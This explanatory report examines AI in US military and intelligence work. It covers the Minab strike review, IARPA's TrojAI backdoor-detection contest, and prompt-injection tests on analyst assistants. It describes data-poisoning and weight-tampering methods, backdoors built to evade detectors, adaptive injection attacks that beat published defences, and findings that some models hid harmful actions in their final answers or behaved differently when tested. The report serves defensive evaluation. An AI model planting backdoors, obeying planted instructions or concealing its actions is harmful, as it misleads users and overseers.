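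An analyst had recorded the change years earlier, in a 2019 note in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, part of which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

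Commanders also had a more general warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

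Later reports gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, lists heavy reliance on AI as a cause, alongside faulty intelligence and old imagery. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier software did not do what those staff had expected.

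On the available evidence, the mistake came from old data and human decisions, including the decision to rely on software for a check that nobody seems to have shown it could do. None of these accounts describes a detector mistaking a school for a naval base, and a higher recognition score for Maven would not have prevented the mistake. Software that compared new images with old ones might have flagged the new wall and the separate entrance, but earlier warnings had already failed to prevent the mistake. The analyst's note never arrived, and commanders bypassed the database alerts. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. Lawfare compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

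A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council judged the human role more severely. It concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building without adequately verifying its intelligence, and that this went beyond negligence to recklessness, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US State Department dismissed the findings as not credible, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports.

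The American inquiry was independent in one respect, because a general from outside Central Command led it. But he submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. Cohen also reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed review of all the intelligence that DIA usually conducts after a noteworthy strike. An official defended the decision, saying the investigation had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That concern has some merit, since DIA runs the database that held the old record, but its analysts could have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault.

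An agency testing for this kind of failure would have to examine the whole path from database to approved target. Testers could choose 100 sites whose use has changed since the last database entry, mix them into an exercise list and run the exercise at wartime speed. Suppose staff and software together reject 85 of them. If 20 entries on a real list of 1,000 targets were equally out of date, the same process would, at the same rate, reject 17 and approve three.

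## TrojAI: searching models for hidden backdoors

The published tests of Maven assumed that the people who built its models wanted them to work. An agency that buys a model also has to consider that someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can set off with a trigger. In 2020 IARPA started TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a programme to find out whether software could detect backdoors by examining a finished model.

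### How a backdoor gets into a model

In the research literature, attackers most often poison the training data. For example, an attacker could take pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the hull, label them as lorries, and slip them into a recogniser's training set. The network would learn to recognise ordinary tanks, but also to classify tanks with a yellow square as lorries. The attacker could then disguise his own tanks by painting yellow squares on them. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites successful attacks in which poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of the training data, and others in which they made up only 0.005 per cent.

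Someone with access to the finished model can instead change its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. A third method is to alter the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. TrojAI excluded this method because a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs.

Someone outside the supplier can also plant a backdoor. Developers take much of their data from the open web, and some large public datasets are spread across many internet domains. When one of those domains expires, an attacker can buy it and change what developers download. Many developers also start from a model that someone else has published, and a backdoor in an image classifier can survive retraining for a new task.

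Training a model on more text does not necessarily make it harder to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. If attackers had needed a fixed share of the text, the largest model would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest.

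The kind of behaviour a backdoor triggers also matters. Reese and colleagues describe separate experiments on whether backdoors survive the later training that makes a language model helpful and safe. A backdoor that stopped the model from giving useful answers survived when only 0.001 per cent of the original training data was poisoned, but one meant to switch off the model's safety rules survived less well, even at 0.1 per cent. A result for one kind of backdoor may therefore not hold for a more harmful one.

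Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss all of these. A test set of 10,000 tank pictures contains no yellow squares unless the testers add them, and on pictures without the squares a backdoored network can score as well as a clean one. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. If the trigger worked only as a yellow square on a tank, a tester who tried a yellow square on a building, or a blue one on a tank, would see nothing wrong.

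### A contest on models nobody else had seen

TrojAI assumed that the buyer had the finished model but had not controlled its training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the tests. Over the programme, the test team built 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with planted backdoors. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

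NIST published some of each round's models for teams to practise on and withheld the rest for testing. Teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the withheld models without a network connection and returned the scores. NIST kept the test models private because researchers could otherwise have examined them by hand, and the programme's aim was to develop detectors that worked without human help.

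Teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours, so NIST kept another set of models, the holdout, to check whether teams were fitting their detectors to the test scores. NIST announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several teams had also met the target on the holdout models. For a later round, the test team plotted three teams' submissions over time and found that detectors often did better on the published models than on the sequestered ones, but not much better on the test set than on the holdout.

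TrojAI also had better ground truth than SKYNET or Lavender, because the testers had planted the backdoors themselves. They could be less sure that the clean models had no similar weaknesses. A network may learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an opponent may be able to exploit much like a backdoor. A detector that flags such a network is marked wrong, though it may have found a real weakness. Concern over false positives was one reason NIST moved on from the second round. Its notice *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) says the new models were the same except for adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs to teach it to resist them.

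At first, NIST scored the detectors mainly by cross-entropy. The penalty for each model is

penalty = −ln(probability the detector gave to the right answer)

A detector that always answers 50 per cent has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Giving the right answer a probability of only 1 per cent incurs a penalty of 4.6. In one 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University averaged 6.19, far worse than always answering 50 per cent, even though it ranked poisoned models above clean ones more often than not. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors.

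The programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Good detectors were then no longer penalised for badly chosen probabilities. But a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what score should count as suspicious, which cannot be worked out from the AUC.

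### Two ways to search

Some detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. For each wrong answer the model could give, the detector searches for the smallest change that produces that answer on many different inputs. In a hypothetical example, it might take a patch of 300 pixels to make a network classify most pictures as a bus, a building or a tank, but only 20 pixels to make it classify them as a lorry. The unusually small patch would suggest a backdoor.

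The search is slow because it has to cover many possible answers and patches. In a 2022 round on object detectors, existing programs needed about 50 hours on average to scan a model, while the contest allowed ten minutes. Purdue University researchers cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Reconstruction can also fail when the trigger isn't small. Some TrojAI triggers, for example, changed the colour of the entire picture, like a photo filter.

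The other family examines the weights without running the model on any input. A detector might calculate the average, the spread and the largest values in each layer, then pass them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. This is fast, but the classifier needs many examples, preferably of the same kind of model. The first round supplied 1,000 examples, while the language-model round of April 2024 supplied 12. Large models are also harder to check this way, since a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes.

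Language models required a different kind of search because an attacker could choose almost any phrase as a trigger. Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the question. This works well when the attacker has trained the model to reply with one fixed sentence.

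### Scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score. The weight-analysis figures come from the developers' own chapters and may not all be for sequestered models.

| Models examined | Trigger or answer search | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
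| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Malicious network traffic, early 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Small differences in this table mean little. The first round had only 100 test models, so its score of 0.91 has a margin of error of about 0.06. The larger gaps are informative, though, and neither approach was better everywhere.

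The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the round had only 12 test models. If six of them were poisoned, a detector that found all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of such backdoors, at 95 per cent confidence. The triggers were also easy to find. Given the word "mercury", one model supplied the rest of its trigger phrase, "laboratory thermometer", because those words had appeared together so often during poisoning.

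Purdue's researchers also tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves, and report an average AUC of 0.98. But the backdoors in these models also produced fixed sentences. For a later set, the TrojAI test team trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a search for one repeated sentence has less to find. The final report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

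### Detectors on models they were not tuned for

NIST warned on its leaderboard page that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality. The test team later checked this by taking detectors from three early rounds, all of which used image classifiers, and running them on models from the other two rounds.

Purdue's second-round detectors did well on that round's models, but their performance carried over only a little to the third round and poorly to the fourth. A team from ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well on the third round and poorly on the other two. These drops are large, considering that adversarial training was the only announced difference between the second and third rounds. There was some progress by the fourth round, when some of Purdue's detectors did well on the second and fourth sets and tolerably on the third.

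Object detectors show the same problem. One weight-analysis method scored 0.96 in August 2022, when all the models came from two architectures and one dataset. In February 2023, with more architectures and datasets, it scored between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on its settings, which is close to guessing. The 0.75 in the table belongs to another team's method. Purdue's trigger search fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. It searches each model from scratch, so it depends less on having seen similar ones.

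Sometimes a simple correction restored much of the lost performance. Rearranging a network's internal units changes the order of its weights but not its answers. One detector scored only 0.54 and 0.44 on digit and road-sign classifiers that started training from different random weights. After its developers sorted the weights by size, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90. A detector from SRI International, an American research institute, scored 0.99 on one set of simulated robots that had to avoid lava and 0.98 on a second set without any retuning.

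These changes altered the material but did not attack the detectors. TrojAI researchers also developed a way to plant backdoors that evades the usual trigger searches by making the model respond less smoothly to inputs close to the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that the method bypassed these searches without weakening the backdoor.

It therefore matters whether the attacker or the detector's developer moves last. When preparing a 2023 round on malicious Android apps, the test team tried existing detectors so that it could make the round difficult. The best of them had an AUC of only 0.62 against the hardest poisoning method. Contestants then received 120 labelled example models to develop their detectors with, and the best detector reached 0.99. A buyer has no labelled examples of a dishonest supplier's backdoors, and the supplier may have tried the published detectors on the model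 before selling it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that a supplier can give any model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. A black-box tester can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model.

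One method of hiding a backdoor uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary model and can then alter small details of an input so that it carries a valid signature. The model gives the answer the supplier wants on that input and its usual answer on all others.

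To tell this model from one without the backdoor, a tester has to find an input on which their answers differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the tester can't find the backdoor efficiently unless signatures can be forged efficiently.

Suppose one input in 2^128 carries a valid signature. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one. The 3/n rule would hold for those random inputs, but not for inputs the supplier has signed.

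The proof assumes that signatures cannot be forged, which most cryptographers accept, and that the supplier controls how the model is built. It leaves open whether someone who inspects the model's internals would notice the signature check. A second result addresses this question only for methods that learn from random features (randomly chosen combinations of the input). With these methods, a supplier can hide a backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

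Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors that testers had planted by ordinary poisoning, and an outsider who can only add documents to a training set lacks the control that the supplier has in these proofs. The second result also applies only to networks trained by particular methods. But a buyer who distrusts the supplier cannot expect a black-box test to catch every backdoor.

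### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the buyer of a model can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Their methods build on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets one work out the answer for a particular input from the answers for random inputs.

A simple case is a function f that obeys the rule f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A buyer who wants f(x), but fears that x contains a trigger, picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

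f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x itself. If r is uniformly random, each of the two questions looks random on its own, so the attacker cannot control either. If the model is wrong on one random input in 1,000, the result is wrong at most twice in 1,000 attempts. Running the procedure three times, with new random numbers each time, and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about one in 80,000.

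This works because the buyer knows a rule that the correct answers obey. The guarantees in *Oblivious Defense* likewise depend on properties of the true answers, not on the model. Nobody seems to know a comparable rule for whether a photograph shows a tank, so the method is of little immediate use for image recognition.

TrojAI tried more general repairs, such as retraining a suspect model on clean data or removing parts of the network. It scored them by fidelity:

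fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of normal performance kept

For clean models, the first factor is 1 because there is no trigger to remove. In the language-model repair round that began in October 2024, 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned, judging by the published averages, so a method that left every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time after its repairs. Another entry cut that to about 40 per cent, but its repaired models scored 25 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, no better than guessing.

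### What a clean scan says about a purchased model

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among models for sale is probably much lower. Suppose it is 1 per cent, and a scanner flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 990 of the 9,900 without. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged models would have backdoors, so a buyer should treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

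A clean result is more useful. The scanner would pass 8,910 clean models and 10 backdoored ones, so the chance that a model which passes has a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. But if half the backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot detect, and it flags those models no more often than clean ones, the chance falls only to about 0.56 per cent. If the supplier has made sure that a backdoor passes this scanner, a clean scan provides no reassurance.

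Reese and colleagues say that scans of models in public repositories with TrojAI detectors have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the scans would have missed the kinds of backdoor that the detectors miss elsewhere.

An agency can estimate what its scanner would catch by planting backdoors of its own. If staff put 20 different backdoors into copies of a similar model and the scanner finds 17, its true detection rate for backdoors like these is probably between 62 and 97 per cent. The staff who plant the backdoors should not also tune the scanner, and they should design some of the backdoors to evade it.

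Because no scan covers everything, the report also recommends checking where models and data came from, filtering inputs and monitoring models in use. The most thorough check on a supplier would be to repeat the training with the agency's own random numbers. That would remove any backdoor that depended on altered weights or tampered randomness, but it would reproduce one that came from poisoned data. Repeating the training of a large language model would also cost about as much as the original training.

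## Language-model assistants for analysts: tests against attackers who adapt

Intelligence agencies have begun giving analysts assistants built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These assistants process large amounts of material written by the people the agencies are watching, so an opponent who cannot tamper with a model's training may still be able to influence its output through what they write.

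### What the agencies use

AI wrote an intelligence report for the Central Intelligence Agency with no human involvement, possibly the first of its kind, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. Their tasks include drafting assessments, verifying findings and identifying trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico report. The Decoder adds that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, and that Ellis said humans would continue to make the important decisions. The CIA does not appear to have published the AI-written report or any assessment of its accuracy.

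CIA director John Ratcliffe has openly accepted some risk, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has a chatbot called ChatDIA, the first to run on the US government's top-secret network. The agency introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it in December, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. According to War Room (2026), an online publication of the US Army War College, the agency uses commercial AI tools to help its analysts rather than replace them.

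DIA also plans to use agents, which are language models that can operate other software. An agent might search a database, open a file or send a message without an analyst approving each step. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reports that the agency is updating ChatDIA to support both agents and a standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Kinney, DIA's chief AI officer, said the agency would pair agents with legacy data before moving on to specific missions.

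### How an opponent gets text into the assistant

A language model receives the developer's rules, the analyst's question and the documents she wants summarised as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the rules and the question priority over any instructions in the documents. This training makes a model less likely to follow a document's instructions, but it does not enforce a separation between instructions and data.

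In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model will process for someone else. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Jailbreaking is a related problem in which the user tries to get around the model's safety rules.

Intelligence agencies collect hostile documents on purpose, whereas most companies can treat them as an exception. A foreign ministry that expects its email to be intercepted could include an instruction to the interceptor's software. The agency would then bring that instruction into its own top-secret network, so the ministry would not need to break in. Isolating the network from the internet makes it harder to use a planted instruction to send secrets out, but the instruction could still change what a summary includes.

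An analyst may see no sign that planted text has manipulated the assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message is a fake advertisement containing planted text. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In intelligence work, the equivalent might be a summary of 200 reports that omits the one about a missile test.

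DIA's plan to start with legacy data is sensible for finding ordinary faults, but it may miss an agent's vulnerability to instructions planted in the text it reads. Messages written before agencies used language models are unlikely to contain such instructions. An agent could handle ten years of old cables without incident and fail on the first new one that an opponent has prepared.

### Twelve defences that had passed their developers' tests

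*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, ten against planted instructions (prompt injection) and two against jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

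The twelve defences work in four ways. Some add wording to the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after an untrusted document. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a second program to filter out suspicious text. The rest rely on a hidden check and assume the attacker does not know about it.

The developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed attacks, which are texts written in advance and used unchanged. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises in response to the results. In their automated version, a language model wrote a text, a program tried it on the defended system and scored the result, and the model used the score to write another. The model could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. For some defences, the team instead trained an attacking model by trial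 and error. They also ran an attack contest with more than 500 human participants.

The table shows how often the automated search succeeded on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, compared with AgentDojo's fixed attack. For the Protect AI filter, the team left out attacks that, for technical reasons, could not have worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
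|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

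The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added a filter and ran only the fixed test would have reported a perfect score, even though the filter contributed nothing. By the 3/n rule, 80 trials without a success would put the upper limit on the fixed attack's success rate at just under 4 per cent, but that limit does not apply to an attacker who can write a different attack.

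Human attackers did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But three participants attempted all 29 scenarios and, working alone, the best of them succeeded in 75 per cent.

These results do not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before processing any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Such a system suits an analyst who wants the same five databases searched every morning, but it is less useful when the assistant has to choose which file to open next based on what it found in the last one. Fixing the sequence of actions also would not, by itself, stop a planted sentence from distorting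 a summary.

The team also assumed a strong attacker who had plenty of computing power and, in most experiments, could see the system's responses. This is the usual assumption in security research, which aims to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. An agency also needs to know how much effort it would take its particular opponents to break it.

### Why success against fixed attacks does not carry over

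Part of the explanation is that lists of known attacks are public, and developers use them to train models and tune filters. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

A fixed test would still mislead if the developer had never seen it, because it measures how often an average attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Suppose that one in 100 of the texts an attacker might write would succeed in a given scenario. A test that tries one text will almost always end in the defender's favour. If the attacker can keep trying unrelated texts, his chance of at least one success in n attempts is

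1 − 0.99^n

which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. After 800, the number that the automated search was allowed, it is above 99.9 per cent.

This hypothetical attacker does not learn from failed attempts, but one who sees the system's responses can drop the approaches that fail and improve those that nearly work. In the scenarios where the automated search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting, so the defence added almost no work for the attacker. MELON had a larger effect for GPT-5 Mini, raising the typical number of attempts from 58 to 110.

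A defence that doubles the number of attempts attackers need is worthwhile if each attempt is expensive or might expose them, but not if they can make thousands in private. A test report would therefore be more useful if it gave the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts instead of a single percentage.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Nasr and colleagues chose the defences they attacked, and most were research prototypes. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the testing company Gray Swan AI ran a larger experiment on models from the leading companies. It was a public contest with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

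Each scenario gave the assistant simulated tools and a policy to follow, and participants tried to make it break the policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They did not know which company's model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model broke its policy in every kind of task that participants attacked.

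Planted text worked much better than direct conversation. The table gives the success rate by type of violation.

| Violation | Direct attack | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These percentages count sessions, and a session can include several attempts, which probably explains why they are higher than the 3.4 per cent of attempts that succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). Participants also chose their own targets, so some of the gap between the columns may exist because they used planted text where they expected it to work. Even so, a gap this wide is bad news for agencies, whose opponents can't use ChatDIA themselves and would normally have to rely on planted text.

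The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With ten tries per task, most models broke their policies in nearly all the tasks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. For example, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but was not correspondingly more robust.

### Better scores and stronger attackers

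Later models have improved, at least by the measures used in these contests. Gray Swan's next contest tested only planted text and also required the assistant's final answer to conceal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1 per cent, because this contest counted attempts instead of sessions and required concealment as well as a harmful action.

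A success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt is low, but an opponent can make many attempts. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, an opponent who planted 500 different texts would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic for an opponent with a particular aim. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so most of an opponent's 500 texts might be aimed at something the model would not do. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which real opponents seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But participants made only about 320 attempts per scenario against this model, and they found new successes at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign of running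 out.

The concealment results also make it less reassuring that a human will make the important decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in about 53 per cent of those cases its final answer met the organisers' criteria for hiding it. Claude Opus 4.5's final answer met those criteria in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action. The user could have found the attack in the log of the assistant's actions, but such logs are long and few people read them. An officer who approves a finished summary is in a similar position to the officers who approved Lavender's targets in seconds, because the evidence of a mistake is in material she hasn't seen.

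Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on other models. Of these, 45 per cent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

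Some of this apparently rapid progress is surely real. But once organisers save successful attacks and replay them, the test is fixed again. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so that they can strengthen those models. A later model may therefore score well partly because its developers trained it on the attacks in the test or on similar ones.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the improvement held against a new attacker, a group of AI agents that worked in parallel, shared notes and built on one another's best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the group tried to make an assistant use a tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user might ask the assistant to book a tutoring session, and the planted text would be written to make it record someone's vital signs in a health tracker.

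The unwanted actions were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to delete a user's files because it recognises deletion as dangerous, but it might have followed a milder instruction from the same source. Tests with obviously harmful goals therefore cannot separate resistance to planted instructions from recognition of harm. The distinction matters in intelligence work because an instruction to leave a paragraph out of a summary does not look dangerous.

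The group of agents reliably succeeded, even against models that had seemed robust in Gray Swan's contest. Three recent models with published weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, were especially vulnerable. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate protections that Google places around Gemini, so their results apply to the models, not the finished products.

They also found every model they tested became easier to attack when the attacking agents were more capable. A measurement of an assistant's resistance can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the assistant, because its opponents can get better attacking models. This is a reason to repeat red-teaming on a schedule as well as after each update.

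Gray Swan now holds its contest repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a bug bounty in which participants attack agents in the form that companies sell.

Averages across models are a poor guide to any one product. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests covering many kinds of agent task, found that the average share of runs compromised by attacks depended on the judge: 19.6 per cent with a language model and 15.4 per cent with a simpler automatic check. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents from which models had to write compliance paperwork, a task fairly close to drafting a report from sources. The attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and 89.7 per cent against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.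 An agency that picks a small model because it can run on the agency's own computers may therefore be more vulnerable to these attacks.

Success rates against Claude Sonnet 5 also varied widely by kind of attack. Four kinds succeeded between 0 and 5 per cent of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often than the average of 10.7 per cent, and an opponent would use that kind.

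### How much secrecy helps

The attackers in all these experiments could see whether they had succeeded. A foreign intelligence service that plants text in its own email will rarely find out what ChatDIA did with it. The service would have to develop the text on another model and hope it also worked on DIA's.

Evidence from replayed attacks suggests that an opponent can reasonably hope an attack developed on one model will work on another, if he practises on a model that is hard to beat. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An opponent who doesn't know which model an agency uses would therefore do well to practise on the strongest one he can buy.

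If the agency uses a commercial model, an attacker may be able to buy the same one. The agency's own instructions, filters and tools would still be unfamiliar to him, and they might spoil an attack that depends on exact wording. Replayed attacks did not always work again, even on the model they had originally beaten. Secrecy therefore offers some protection, but an agency can only find out how much by testing. It could have two red teams attack the same assistant, one with full access and the other with only a public model and a general description of the system. The difference between their success rates would estimate how much protection secrecy gives, at least against attackers of similar skill.

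The teams should use documents that look like the agency's real ones. In Gray Swan's first contest limited to planted text, attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against coding assistants and 4.8 per cent against assistants using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they took from real work sessions, may have resembled material from the models' safety training. A model may also behave more carefully when it detects a test than it does in use, in which case a good result would be weaker evidence of how it treats a real intercepted message.

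### Errors with no attacker

An assistant can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. Nasr and colleagues report that, with no attack and no defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary office tasks, such as arranging meetings. Newer models would probably do better, and these tasks differ from intelligence analysis. The results also show that securing an assistant can make it less useful. Behind the Protect AI filter, the model completed only 39 per cent of the tasks, while the adaptive attacker still succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

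A filter that blocks text resembling instructions could do more damage at an intelligence agency than in an office, because some of the most valuable documents an agency collects, such as military orders, consist almost entirely of instructions. Before installing a filter, an agency could run it on 1,000 genuine captured orders and count how many it blocks.

Tests of attacks often leave accuracy out altogether. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, for example, did not check whether the models' documents were correct when nobody had interfered. To measure the accuracy of a summary, testers can split it into separate claims and compare each one with the source it cites. A high score on single claims can still mean many faulty summaries. If 98 per cent of claims are right, errors are independent and each summary contains 20 claims, the share of summaries without an error is

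0.98^20 = 0.67

so one summary in three contains at least one mistake. If there is a single false claim among the 20, an analyst who checks five at random will find it a quarter of the time.

Checking a summary's claims against its sources measures something like precision, so it doesn't detect omissions. Detecting them takes a measure like recall, which requires someone to first read the original documents and list what a good summary should include. This is slow, and analysts will disagree about some items, but no easier check would expose an attack that works by leaving something out.

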